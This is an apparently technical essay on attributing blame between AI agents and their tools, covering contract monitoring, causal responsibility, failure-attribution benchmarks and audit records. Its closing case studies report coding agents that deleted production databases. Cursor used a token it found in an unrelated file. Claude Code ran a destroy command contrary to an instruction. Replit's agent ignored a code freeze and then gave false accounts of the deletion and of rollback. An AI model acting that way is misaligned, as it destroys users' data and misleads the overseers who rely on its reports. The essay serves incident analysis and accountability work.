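| A must do x | A does not attempt x | A |
| A must do x | A attempts x, but B does not | B |
| A must not do x | Both attempt x, so it succeeds | A |
| A may do x | A attempts x, but B does not | B |

A party is passively to blame if it neglects an action that it or the other party must do, and actively to blame if it attempts something it is forbidden to do. In case A, the agent would be actively to blame for requesting 100 euros only if the tool paid, because without the forbidden payment nobody has broken the rule. Under the demanding refund contract, the agent is to blame for the request itself.

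Both sides can also be at fault. Suppose the tool must, in a single step, pay a refund and record it in a log that the agent must countersign. The tool attempts the record but not the payment, and the agent does not countersign. Kharraz and colleagues blame the tool for the missing payment and the agent for the missing record. A monitor that stops at the first failed check would report only one of them, depending on which check the programmer put first. But if the two failures occur in different steps, Kharraz and colleagues blame only the party that failed first.

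They prove that if the parties satisfy a contract, neither is blamed. The refund contract therefore gives no grounds for blame in case G, however much the shop lost. The same applies in case F if the contract requires the amount to be in range only when it is checked.

A contract can fail without anyone being to blame. Suppose one rule requires the agent to issue an approved refund by the end of Friday, and another forbids refunds while a fraud review is open. If the review is open all day Friday, the agent will break one of the rules whatever it does. An ordinary monitor blames the agent for whichever rule it breaks.

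Kharraz and colleagues say that two contracts conflict at a given point if the parties have not yet satisfied or violated them together, but every possible next step would violate them. They then assign blame to neither party, which leaves the contract's author to correct the rules. One weakness is that this definition covers only the next step, so an agent that could have issued the refund on Thursday, before the review began, still escapes blame on Friday.

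Contracts can also allow a second chance. In the robot example, one robot detects a package and tries twice to lift it, but the other declines to help both times and gets the blame. If the first robot had not tried again, it would have been blamed instead. Kharraz and colleagues define a mistake score, which counts failures that a party later repaired. A shop could use this score to spot a refund tool that often works only on the second attempt, even though the tool never breaks its contract.

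Their logic covers two parties that act in lockstep, and they leave other arrangements to future work. It is therefore a poor fit for case E, where the problem is that the agent doesn't learn what the tool has done.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number. If an action was a cause of an outcome, its degree of responsibility is

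1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that action alone. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is decisive and has responsibility 1. The degrees are not shares, so they don't have to add up to 1.

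Suppose the refund tool pays the 100 euros in case D, and the agent would have requested 90 if the balance tool had reported 90. The balance tool's report and the agent's request each have responsibility 1 for the overpayment, because changing either would have prevented it. Now suppose two agents each request 100 euros on the order and the tool pays both. Either payment alone would have exceeded the limit, so each request has responsibility 1/2.

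Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, as the degree of responsibility a party could expect its action to have, given what it knew beforehand. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets. If each marksman thinks any of the ten is equally likely to have them, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The marksman who actually had the live bullets has responsibility 1 for the death, and the others have 0.

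The same calculation works for case E. Suppose the agent thinks, after the timeout, that there is a 20% chance that the first payment went through:

| Possible situation | Probability | Responsibility of the second request for an overpayment |
|---|---|---|
| The first payment went through | 0.2 | 1 |
| The first payment failed | 0.8 | 0 |

blame = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

The first payment had gone through, so the second request has a responsibility of 1 but a blame of only 0.2. If the agent had read the ledger and seen the total of 80, both the probability and the blame would have been 1.

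The right figure depends on what the agent should have known. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The blame is 0 given what the doctor knew, but a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known about the danger and checked the patient's blood pressure, which would make the blame high. In case E, a clause that requires the agent to read the ledger settles this question in advance. Without such a clause, an investigator has to choose a probability, and a language model may leave no reliable record of how likely it thought each situation was.

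These numbers leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the party, so they are not moral judgements. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015) identifies causes but does not assign blame, on the view that blame also depends on intention and the ability to choose.

### Would correct behaviour have prevented the loss?

*A general framework for blaming in component-based systems*, by Gregor Gössler and Daniel Le Métayer (2015), compares what happened with what would have happened if a component had behaved correctly. Its method can clear a component that broke its contract if the breach had little or no effect on the outcome.

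Gössler and Aştefănoaei (2014), in *Blaming in Component-Based Real-Time Systems*, work out this approach for systems in which timing matters:

1. Find the components whose recorded behaviour broke their contracts.
2. Choose a suspect, and cut its record just before its first mistake. Remove anything in the other records that could not have happened without the mistake.
3. Work out every way in which the run could have continued with correct behaviour. Any mistakes by others that did not depend on the suspect stay in the record.
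4. If none of these runs breaks the system's safety rule, the suspect's failure was a cause.

The method can find that two components both caused a failure. In one example, several processes take turns using a resource. The second process takes it at time 3 and should release it by time 4, but keeps it until time 6. The third should wait until time 7 but takes it at time 6, just before the second releases it. If either had followed its contract, they would not have held the resource at the same time.

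Gössler and Aştefănoaei's analysis can clear the component that failed first. In a simulated pacemaker, one component fails to send a signal that is due at 400 milliseconds. At 800 milliseconds, another component stimulates the heart's upper chamber only 200 milliseconds after a beat in the lower chamber, although the safety rule requires at least 850. A monitor that stops at the first failed check blames the first component. The analysis blames only the second, because the early stimulation did not depend on the missing signal.

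The refund tool could produce the same disagreement. Suppose the agent requests 0 euros, which breaks the precondition, and the tool does nothing. The agent then makes a valid request for 50 euros, and the tool pays it twice. Judging by the first failed check, the agent is at fault, but the shop would have overpaid even without the request for 0 euros, so only the tool's failure caused the overpayment.

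In case D, the result depends on the agent's contract. If the agent must stay within the true limit, both the agent and the balance tool broke their contracts, and both failures were causes. If the agent only has to stay within the reported balance, the balance tool's failure was the only cause. *Causality and Decision-making* (2025) describes a similar chain in a web service, where the analysis traces an error that users see on the front end to a database fault.

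This method depends only on what a correct agent could have done, so nobody has to predict what the language model would have done with the right balance. However, it cannot distinguish an agent that relied on the wrong figure from one that would have requested 100 euros anyway.

Two improper requests can also each be enough to cause a failure, so that correcting only one would not prevent it. Dimitrova, Majumdar and Prabhu (2019), in *Causality Analysis for Concurrent Reactive Systems (Extended Abstract)*, distinguish two tests. Suspects pass the first if their correct behaviour would have prevented the failure despite everyone else's mistakes, and the second if their mistakes alone would have caused it. When two agents each request 100 euros, each agent passes the second test but not the first. Gössler and Aştefănoaei use a version of the first test, so they would count the two agents together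 as a cause, but neither agent alone.

The table compares the approaches in cases D to G. It assumes that the contracts contain none of the extra clauses discussed above, that both tools have contracts, and that the refund tool pays in case D:

| Case | First failed check | Actions with responsibility 1 for the loss | Broken contracts that caused the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Balance tool | Wrong report, agent's request | Balance tool and agent |
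| E | Agent | Both requests, lost reply | Agent |
| F | No one | Agent's request, colleague's refund | None |
| G | No one | Customer's note, agent's request | None |

In case F, two people or programs are responsible even though both did what they were supposed to do. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame would be low for both if neither had reason to expect the other's refund.

Gössler and Aştefănoaei prove that every violation of the safety rule has a cause, but they assume that the rule holds whenever all components keep their contracts. This assumption fails in Case F, where everyone kept their contract and the shop still refunded too much. The violation has no cause because no contract required anyone to keep the balance unchanged between the check and the payment.

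A monitor that stops the run also limits the evidence available to these analyses. In case D, stopping at the wrong balance prevents the overpayment, but it leaves no evidence of whether the agent would have relied on that balance.

The causal methods have weaknesses too. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* mentions a counterexample to an earlier method by Gössler and colleagues, which missed some causes because it did not fully capture how one component's behaviour affected another's. Results can also depend on how the investigator models the system. In Chockler and Halpern's example of two children throwing rocks at a bottle, the first child's responsibility is 1/2 in a simple model but can be 1 in a model that also includes whose rock hits the bottle.

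Even two logically equivalent descriptions can give different answers about what caused an outcome. *Counterfactual Causality from First Principles?* (Gössler, Sokolsky and Stefani, 2017) gives an example with three switches, A, B and C, each of which can be set to −1, 0 or 1. One lamp is on if at least two switches have the same setting. Another is on if at least one of the three settings is unused. These conditions are equivalent, so the lamps are always on or off together. But when A is 1 and the other two are −1, a 2015 version of Halpern's definition counts A as a cause of the second lamp being on but not of the first.

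## How often does the blamed party contain the real defect?

The blamed party may not contain the defect, for instance because another program gave it a bad value. Researchers have studied how often blame leads to the defect by planting bugs in ordinary programs and checking where the monitor assigns blame. Nobody appears to have run the same experiment on agents and tools. Researchers who study failed agent runs mostly use a language model to find the mistake in the trace.

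### How blame moves towards a bug

In 2020, Lazarek, King and colleagues, in *Does Blame Shifting Work?*, used a program that lists the prime numbers to show how programmers follow blame. The program starts with 2, 3, 4 and so on, keeps the first number, removes its multiples, and repeats this with the numbers that are left. It has three parts:

- `sift` removes all multiples of a given number from a stream of numbers.
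- `sieve` keeps the first number, calls `sift` to remove its multiples, and does the same with the rest.
- `primes` is the stream that `sieve` returns when it starts from 2.

The researchers planted a bug in `sift`. It should remove numbers that leave no remainder when divided, but it removes those that leave a remainder of 1. When it should remove the multiples of 2, it drops 3 and keeps 4.

At first, only `primes` has a precise contract, which requires every number in the stream to be prime. The monitor finds the 4 and blames `primes`. This verdict is correct under the contract, but a programmer who reads the code of `primes` finds nothing to repair, because `primes` only passes on what `sieve` returned. The programmer then adds stricter contracts to the parts that supplied the bad number:

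| Contract added | Result of the check | Blamed part |
|---|---|---|
| `sieve` returns whole numbers | Passes, because 4 is a whole number | Still `primes` |
| `sieve` returns no number that is divisible by an earlier one | Fails, because 4 is divisible by 2 | `sieve` |
| `sift` returns no multiple of the number it was given | Fails, because 4 is a multiple of 2 | `sift` |

Lazarek and colleagues call this procedure blame shifting. It works for tools too, as with the contract on the balance tool in case D.

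### A simulated programmer

To test blame shifting on many bugs, the researchers replaced the human programmer with an algorithm, later named the "rational programmer". It reacts only to error messages:

1. Run the program until it stops with an error.
2. Make the contract of the blamed component one level more precise.
3. Repeat until the blamed component already has its most precise contract.
4. Count the search as a success if that component contains the planted bug.

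Across seven Racket programs, the algorithm made 43,745 searches, and 276 of them (0.6%) ended at the wrong component. But the researchers included only bugs that the most precise contracts could detect.

In *An Investigation of the Pragmatics of Debugging with Contracts and Gradual Types*, Lazarek (2024) dropped that restriction. The bugs came from small automatic changes to seven programs, such as replacing + with −. Lazarek kept the 360 changed programs that crashed even without contracts. Each module could have no contract, a contract that checked only types, or the most precise contract Lazarek could write without repeating the module's code. Different combinations of these options gave more than 45,000 starting points.

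Lazarek compared three ways of choosing the next module. One followed blame and, when the error came without blame, used the stack trace, which lists the calls in progress when the program stopped. Another used only stack traces, and the last chose at random:

| Method | Searches that found the bug |
|---|---|
| Blame, with stack traces as a fallback | Just under 90% |
| Stack traces only | Just under 90% |
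| Random choice | Just over 90% |

Random choice does well on this measure because a program has a limited number of modules, so the search usually reaches the right one eventually. Lazarek therefore also compared search lengths and concluded that blame and stack traces both gave real guidance. Blame led to more searches of at most two steps, but stack traces sometimes found the bug in one step or none, which blame never did.

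The 90% figure does not measure the accuracy of blame, because about two-thirds of the blame method's successful searches never received a blame verdict. In about two-thirds of the faulty programs, even the most precise contracts detected nothing before the crash, often because the program crashed before a bad value reached the boundary between two modules, where the contracts were.

In the 13,800 searches for bugs that contracts could detect, blame succeeded where stack traces failed about 4% of the time, and the reverse happened about 6% of the time. Lazarek concludes that blame helps to locate bugs, but that plain stack traces seem to help just as much.

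This near tie may not hold for agents. All the modules in the experiment ran inside one program, so a stack trace could list any of them. When an agent calls a tool on another company's server, the agent's stack trace ends at the network connection and cannot show which function failed there. A contract on the reply can still identify the tool.

### Why some bugs defeated the contracts

Roughly 1,100 of the failed searches, about 8% of the 13,800, had the same cause. They all came from `dungeon`, a program that generates game maps and has several components that draw numbers from a shared sequence.

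Lazarek uses a smaller program, whose sequence is 1, 2, 3, 30, to explain the problem. The first function should take two numbers and the second should take the next one. Both pass their numbers to a third function that accepts nothing above 10. A bug makes the first function take three numbers, so the second receives 30, passes it on and gets the blame, although its code is correct.

No contract on the second function could move the blame, because the broken rule concerned how many numbers each function may take. Racket's standard contracts could not express such a protocol, but trace contracts now can. Agents that share a daily quota could have the same problem if one of them makes too many requests.

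Another limit appeared in a route planner for Boston's public transport, which should print a message whenever the passenger has to change lines but sometimes omits it or adds an unnecessary one. A contract would have had to copy the program's private code to describe this behaviour exactly, so Lazarek used a weaker one, which missed some of the planted bugs. A developer who writes contracts for a vendor's tool has even less access to its internal rules and may also have to accept weak contracts.

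The experiment is also simpler than real debugging. Each program contained one planted bug, but real systems can contain several, and blame may reasonably lead to any of them. Human programmers follow hunches and take shortcuts, which the algorithm never does.

### When the interface description is wrong

Two further experiments used gradual types, which let programmers add types to only some modules of a program. Checks at the boundaries between typed and untyped modules can then assign blame, as in the blame theorem. The simulated programmer adds types to the blamed module and succeeds when the type checker finds the mistake.

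*How to Evaluate Blame for Gradual Types* (Lazarek, Greenman and colleagues, 2021) tested 72,192 scenarios with type mistakes planted in the code of ten programs. *How to Evaluate Blame for Gradual Types, Part 2* (Lazarek, Greenman and colleagues, 2023) tested 29,400 scenarios with the mistakes planted in type interfaces instead. A type interface is a separate file that declares the types of an untyped library, and someone other than the library's author often writes it.

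Both compared wrappers, which check a value completely, with shallow checks, which might confirm that a value is a list but not look at what the list contains:

| Information used | Mistake in the code (2021) | Mistake in the interface (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Blame from wrappers | 85–90% | Nearly 90% |
| Blame from shallow checks | 85–90% | Nearly 70% |
| Wrappers, but only their stack traces | Under 80% | About 45% |
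| No type checks, only ordinary stack traces | Under 80% | Just under 65% |

When the code was wrong, blame had a modest advantage over stack traces. In about 11% of scenarios, blame from wrappers succeeded where their stack traces failed, and the reverse never happened, but blame rarely made the search shorter. The experiment may understate the advantage because it included only mistakes that crash the program even without type checks.

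The advantage was much larger when the interface was wrong. In one example, an interface declares that a library function returns a list of hash tables, but the function returns lists of pairs. A client programmer, relying on the interface, writes code that looks up a user's age in a hash table. Without type checks, the program crashes in the client's code and the stack trace lists only the client's modules, so the programmer searches for the bug in code that correctly followed the interface.

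A wrapper catches the bad result as it leaves the library and blames the boundary between the library and its interface. The stack trace from the same check is of little use because most of the calls in progress at that moment belong to the client. In about 11,500 scenarios, the wrappers detected the mistake, but the simulated programmer got stuck because it ignored the blame.

A tool's description can also be wrong. Suppose a balance tool's output schema declares a number, but the tool returns the text "90 EUR". The harness fails when it calculates with this value, and the error log points to the harness's code. A check on the tool's reply would instead point to the tool and its schema.

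We can only infer that blame would help as much with agents and their tools, since Lazarek and colleagues tested only Racket programs. Their simulated programmer could add types to the library's code, whereas an agent's developer usually can't edit the code of a vendor's tool. A language model might also interpret "90 EUR" correctly and continue, so no error would appear. Type checks would miss a tool that returns cents when its description specifies euros, because both are numbers.

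### Asking a model to find the mistake

Automated failure attribution needs no contract. A language model or other program receives the trace of a failed run and names the agent that made the decisive mistake and the step where it occurred.

Most of this research builds on Who&When, a benchmark from 2025. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), it contains 184 failed runs from two systems in which several agents worked together, all based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each run has a label for the decisive step. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, define that step as follows:

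decisive step = the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed

Researchers report two scores:

agent accuracy = runs with the right agent named / all runs

step accuracy = runs with the right step named / all runs

Suppose an agent acted at steps 2, 5 and 9, and made the decisive mistake at step 5. A judge that selects step 9 has identified the right agent but the wrong step. Identifying the agent is therefore easier than identifying the step, especially when one agent takes most of the steps.

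Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested twelve models in October 2026. These are the results for four of them on the benchmark's two parts, whose runs average 9 and 29 steps:

| Model | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
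| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| Gemma 4B | 27% | 8% | 61% | 7% |

Of the twelve models, GPT-5.6 Terra had the best step accuracy on short runs, and Opus 4.8 had the best on long runs. Agent accuracy can be a poor guide to step accuracy. On long runs, Gemma 4B, a small open model, named the right agent 61% of the time but the right step only 7% of the time.

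The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so one long run would change a score by almost 4 points. The differences between the three larger models are too small to rank them. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

Some researchers also count an answer as correct if it is close to the labelled step. *DeFA* (2026) tested a method in which a model goes through the trace one step at a time. Depending on the model, the method named the exact step in 22 to 27% of runs and came within three steps in about 60%. The 60% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a margin of three steps either way can cover seven steps of a nine-step run.

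### Tracing an error back to its source

A failed run often contains several wrong steps, because later agents repeat or build on an earlier mistake. Trying out corrections does not always show which step introduced the error. *SIRCA* (2026) points out that it is hard to distinguish where an error began from where it spread by looking only at each step's effect on the final outcome.

Liao and colleagues address this by working backwards from the point where the failure becomes visible, much as blame shifting does. Their method, EMFA, has five stages:

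1. Find the step where the failure became visible, such as a wrong final answer.
2. Work out which steps used information from which earlier steps.
3. Trace the error through these connections, and look for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress.
4. Select up to four candidate steps.
5. Ask a model whether repairing each candidate would have prevented the failure.

EMFA improved on the best previous step accuracy by 4.40 percentage points on the short runs and 3.45 points on the long ones. The full benchmark has only 58 long runs, so the second gain amounts to two more runs.

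In EMFA's last stage, the model judges what would have happened if the step had been corrected, but EMFA does not correct the step and rerun the system to confirm that judgment. In blame shifting, the programmer does run the program with the stricter contract to see whether the blame moves.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether models do poorly because they cannot recognise the decisive step or because they recognise it but fail to report it. Using seven small open models, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to identify the decisive step. For Qwen 7B on short runs, step accuracy was 14% with the best prompt and 48% with the probe.

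The researchers then tried "grafting", which strengthens the link between the parts of the model that focus on the decisive step and the parts that determine its answer. This raised Qwen 7B's step accuracy to 30%. They conclude that the models contain information about the mistake that does not appear in their answers.

The grafting result supports this, but the comparison between probe and prompt is not entirely fair because only the probe was trained on runs with labelled mistakes. The probe could have learned regularities such as where in a run mistakes usually occur. Position does seem to be informative, since *StepFinder* (2026), another trained method, is designed to give more weight to early steps.

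### How certain is the "true" cause?

An accuracy score is only as reliable as the labels it is measured against. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) warns that labels for individual steps are expensive and often ambiguous, because finding the decisive step can require expert knowledge of the task. More than one step may also meet the definition of decisive, as the balance tool's report and the agent's request do in case D. Under the benchmark's rule, the earliest of these would count as the decisive step.

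Who&When Pro avoids some of this uncertainty by creating its own failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers inserted one error into a successful run and kept the altered run only if it failed. This gave them 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. The Racket experiments used planted bugs in much the same way. Even so, DeFA notes that some of the benchmark's runs have more than one acceptable answer.

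Planted errors can also be easier to find than natural ones. When testing on this benchmark, *BLADE* (2026) had to remove data that revealed where the errors were planted. It also withheld the correct answers to the tasks, which investigators often lack. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) instead collects long runs that failed without planted errors, and people reviewed every label.

### Can these methods find a faulty tool?

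Liao and colleagues use a form in which the answer always includes an agent, because every step belongs to one. If the refund tool pays twice, the judge has to choose an agent's step, even if every agent behaved correctly.

Other systems leave tool faults off their list of possible failures. *FAMA* (Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of tool-using agents into four groups: breaking a policy, misreading a tool's output, misunderstanding the context or making things up, and stopping too early. All four are mistakes by the agent. This suits the paper's aim of choosing helpers that improve the agent, but anyone investigating an incident with these groups could never find a tool at fault.

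Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, study something closer to contract blame. They assign each fault to the model, the harness, the environment or the grader that scored the run, and they label which two components were interacting and which one was at fault. A broken tool would presumably count as part of the environment.

One dataset contains 50 failed agent runs labelled by people. The records have a median length of 286,000 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) and include log files as well as the agent's steps. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved an F1 score of 0.471 in a single attempt, where 1 is perfect.

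Raj and colleagues found that judges tend to settle on the first plausible explanation. They therefore asked the judge three more times to challenge its answer and look for evidence it had not yet read, which raised the score to 0.608. Asking it only to reconsider gave 0.479. But with GPT-5.5, both instructions raised the score from 0.356 to 0.569, so the benefit of the added search depends on the model.

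These scores combine all fault categories, so they do not show how often a judge can tell a faulty tool from a faulty agent. No benchmark appears to measure that on a large scale.

### Contracts or a model as judge?

The 90% success rates in the Racket experiments are not directly comparable with step accuracies of around 50%. The simulated programmer had to find a module rather than a single step, and it could change contracts and rerun the program many times. A judge of agent runs usually gets one finished trace.

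The two approaches also have different strengths:

| | Contract monitor | Model that reads the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Only failures that a written condition detects | Any run that somebody knows has failed |
| Repeatability | Same contract and same values give the same verdict | The answer can change with the model, the prompt or the attempt |
| Cost | Somebody has to write the contracts, but each check is cheap | No contracts to write, but a model has to read every failed run |
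| Basis of the verdict | The contract | The model's judgement, which researchers test against labels |

The main argument for using a model is that it can recognise mistakes that the written conditions may not cover, such as an agent misunderstanding the customer. But a person or a test first has to notice that the run failed, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that agents can fail silently, unlike ordinary programs that stop with an error. A contract can flag the failure on its own if the monitor can observe the broken condition.

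Repeatability matters when two companies dispute fault, because each may want to check the verdict. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduces another benchmark, averages its results over three attempts. DeFA has the model choose its most likely output each time, which reduces variation but does not make the answer right. More attempts can also make a verdict worse. Raj and colleagues found that further questions often made the judge replace its answer with a wrong one on short runs, where it had already read most of the evidence.

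Lazarek had to write two contracts for every module before the experiment, while the monitor usually takes milliseconds to check a single call. A judge needs no such preparation, but reading hundreds of thousands of tokens several times for each failure is slow and expensive. StepFinder is faster and cheaper because it uses a language model only to convert the steps into numbers, which a smaller program then analyses. However, that program needs training, and training data can also be expensive. AgenTracer, another trained method, learned from about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps.

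An investigator can combine the approaches by starting from the monitor's verdict and asking a model which earlier tool might have supplied the bad value. The investigator then writes a contract for that tool and checks whether it fails. An ordinary program can be rerun for this check, but an agent may act differently the second time, so it is safer to test the new contract against the recorded arguments and results. A contract like the balance tool's also needs the recorded ledger totals.

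## What should an incident audit record and conclude?

An investigator can test a past call against a contract only if someone kept the values needed to evaluate it, so people must decide what to record before anything goes wrong. After an incident, the investigator should follow a fixed order of steps so that someone else with the same record would reach the same verdict.

### What to record for each call

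A record of case B, in which the tool pays a 50-euro refund twice, could look like this:

```
call              417
caller            shop agent
supplier          refund tool
contract          refund, version 3, by the payments team
arguments         order 8812, amount 50
amount came from  customer's message
state before      captured 120, refunded 30   (ledger, 14:03:21)
precondition      held
reply             "done"
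state after       refunded 130                (ledger, 14:03:24)
postcondition     failed: total_rises_by_amount
repeat of         none
not monitored     payment provider
verdict           refund tool
```

Anyone with version 3 of the contract can repeat both checks from this record, without running the agent again.

Leaving out an entry can change the verdict:

| Missing entry | Possible mistake |
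|---|---|
| Contract version and author | The investigator applies a later version, or has nobody to ask about a doubtful condition |
| State that the checks read | A total of 130 looks the same whether the agent asked for too much or the tool paid twice |
| Result of each check | "Not checked" passes for "held" |
| Labels of caller and supplier | A sub-agent's request counts against the main agent |
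| Link to earlier attempts | A repeat after a timeout looks like a new request |
| Origin of the value | Nobody can trace a wrong figure to the tool that supplied it |
| Parties without a monitor | A lack of recorded failures passes for good behaviour |

A coding agent's log should also record the instructions and permissions in force at the time and the credential the agent used, because coding agents can run almost any command. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users specify which actions need their approval (Fortune, 2026), and those settings are part of what the user and the agent agreed. The log should contain the credential's name and what it permits, but not the secret itself, because anyone reading the log could use it.

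The monitor should write the first half of the entry before the tool runs and store it where the agent cannot delete it, because an agent that can erase a database may also be able to erase a log on the same server.

### From the record to a verdict

The investigator can then work through six steps:

1. Find the earliest failed check, and list the later ones too. An early failure may be harmless, like the request for 0 euros that came before a double payment.
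2. Confirm that the monitor checked the precondition. If it tested only the postcondition, work out the precondition from the recorded state. Without that state, the tool may be a scapegoat.
3. Ask who controlled the offending value. It may have come from the caller, the tool or the contract's own code.
4. Test the contract. Run it on calls that everyone agrees went well, compare it with the vendor's documentation, and confirm that it was in force at the time.
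5. Follow the value upstream. If another tool supplied it, apply the same steps to that tool's call. Stop at the party that created the value, or where the records end.
6. Issue a verdict that names the contract and its version.

Testing the contract comes before the upstream search because a mistaken condition would send the investigator looking for a defect that does not exist. There are five possible verdicts:

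| Verdict | Grounds |
|---|---|
| Agent | The agent broke a sound condition that was in force |
| Tool | The precondition held and the postcondition failed |
| Contract author | The condition was wrong, or the contract's code misused a value |
| Shared | Two parties broke separate duties, and both breaches contributed to the loss |
| Undetermined | A necessary check or value is missing |

If every check passed, the audit should report that nobody broke a contract. The next question is then whether a contract was missing.

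### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and its hosting provider, Railway, also published an account.

The agent was Cursor, a coding program running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that a credential did not match. According to Crane, it decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a single `volumeDelete` request. The volume held the production database, and its backups disappeared with it.

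No contract monitor was running, so an investigator has to apply the rules the parties had written down. For the agent's call to Railway's API, the precondition was a valid token and a volume identifier, and the postcondition was that Railway deletes the volume. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes "the contract" this way: a program authenticates and sends a command, and the command runs. Both conditions held. Even the loss of the backups matched Railway's documentation, which Crane quotes as stating that "wiping a volume deletes all backups".

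The agent also had duties to PocketOS. When asked for an explanation, it quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user requested them. `volumeDelete` is not a git command, so on a strict reading this rule does not cover the deletion. The agent also quoted a rule never to guess, and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This second rule covers the deletion, but no simple program could check whether the agent had guessed. The verdict is "agent", under a rule that existed before the incident but has to be interpreted by a person.

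The upstream search is incomplete because neither account traces how the agent obtained the volume's identifier, which was the offending value. If another tool had listed the volume as belonging only to staging, that tool would share the fault.

PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and the two companies disagree about how its access could have been limited. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says tokens could be limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but that this one had access to the whole account. He concedes that Railway's process did not make the right choice obvious. The accounts are partly compatible, because Abdelwahab describes limits on where a token works, and Crane also wanted limits on what it can do there. Railway's documentation from the day PocketOS created the token would settle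 most of the dispute.

The reported size of the loss also depends on when the account was written. Crane wrote roughly 30 hours after the deletion, when PocketOS had only a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the data.

### Contracts written afterwards

Before the incident, a volume deleted through Railway's dashboard could be restored for 48 hours, but a deletion through the programming interface took effect at once. Railway then extended the 48-hour rule to that interface. The new rule gives a different verdict on the same request:

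| Contract | Duty of Railway's interface | Verdict on the interface |
|---|---|---|
| In force in April | Delete the volume | Kept its contract |
| Adopted afterwards | Keep the volume recoverable for 48 hours | Broke its contract |

The second verdict rests on a hindsight contract, which is one written after the incident. Such a contract is a good way to prevent a repeat, but it cannot show that Railway broke a promise in April. An audit should therefore mark every verdict that depends on one.

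A better argument against Railway relies on the company's own philosophy, which Abdelwahab writes has always been that users can undo every action. If Railway meant this to apply to its programming interface, the old postcondition was too lenient, and Railway was at fault as the contract's author even though the interface worked as documented. However, Abdelwahab wrote this after the incident, so an earlier design document would be stronger evidence of what Railway intended.

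### When every tool did what it was told

In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost an online course platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, which he wrote as alexeyondata, describes how Claude Code deleted the database using Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure.

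Terraform keeps a state file that lists everything it manages. Grigorev had moved to a new computer and left this file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to create it again. Grigorev noticed, stopped the process and asked the agent to delete only the new duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the state file from the old computer so the agent could compare the two sets of resources.

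The agent instead replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production system. It then proposed `terraform destroy`, which removes everything listed in the state file, saying this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates individually. Terraform removed the whole production system, and Amazon's cloud service deleted the database and its snapshots as requested. Amazon's support staff found a remaining snapshot and restored it 24 hours later.

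Every tool satisfied its contract. The commands were valid and had their documented effects, so a monitor on Terraform or on Amazon's service would have recorded only passes. The harm came from the agent's choice of command and state file.

The failed contract was between Grigorev and the agent, which was supposed to delete only the duplicates. He gave this instruction before the deletion, so it is not a hindsight contract, although its wording comes from his later account. The agent controlled the offending value because it replaced the state file, so the verdict is again "agent".

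Grigorev reaches a different conclusion and calls the incident "my fault". He had let the agent run Terraform commands without reviewing them, and he saw its proposal to use `destroy` but did not stop it. Claude had earlier advised him to keep the new project's infrastructure separate, but he declined, to save perhaps 5 to 10 dollars a month. These decisions helped cause the loss, but none broke a contract, because no rule required him to review the commands. He has since adopted such a rule, and now reviews every plan and runs every destructive command himself. If that rule had been in force at the time, he would have shared the fault.

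Code could have enforced the original instruction. Terraform can list what it would destroy before destroying it, and a monitor could have compared that list with the list of duplicates. The production database would have been on Terraform's list but not on the list of duplicates.

### When the agent is the main witness

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. The agent deleted his production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. According to SFist (2025), the agent also disregarded an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them. That instruction predates the incident, and an auditor can easily test whether the agent followed it by checking the record for a proposal before the change.

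It is harder to establish whether this breach caused the loss. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* reports that the agent first told Lemkin that the database appeared empty and that something must have cleared it since his last session. The agent then said that it had run a database command, `npm run db:push`, without permission because it had panicked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent deleted the data, so it is unlikely that something else had emptied the database before the command ran. A database log with the times of the command and the deletion would be better evidence than the agent's account.

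The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work, but he recovered the data, according to Fortune (2025). The Stack quotes Replit's documentation as stating that a rollback includes database changes. Lemkin's company, SaaStr, says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation about rollbacks. If Lemkin had relied on the agent's answer, he might have given up on data that still existed.

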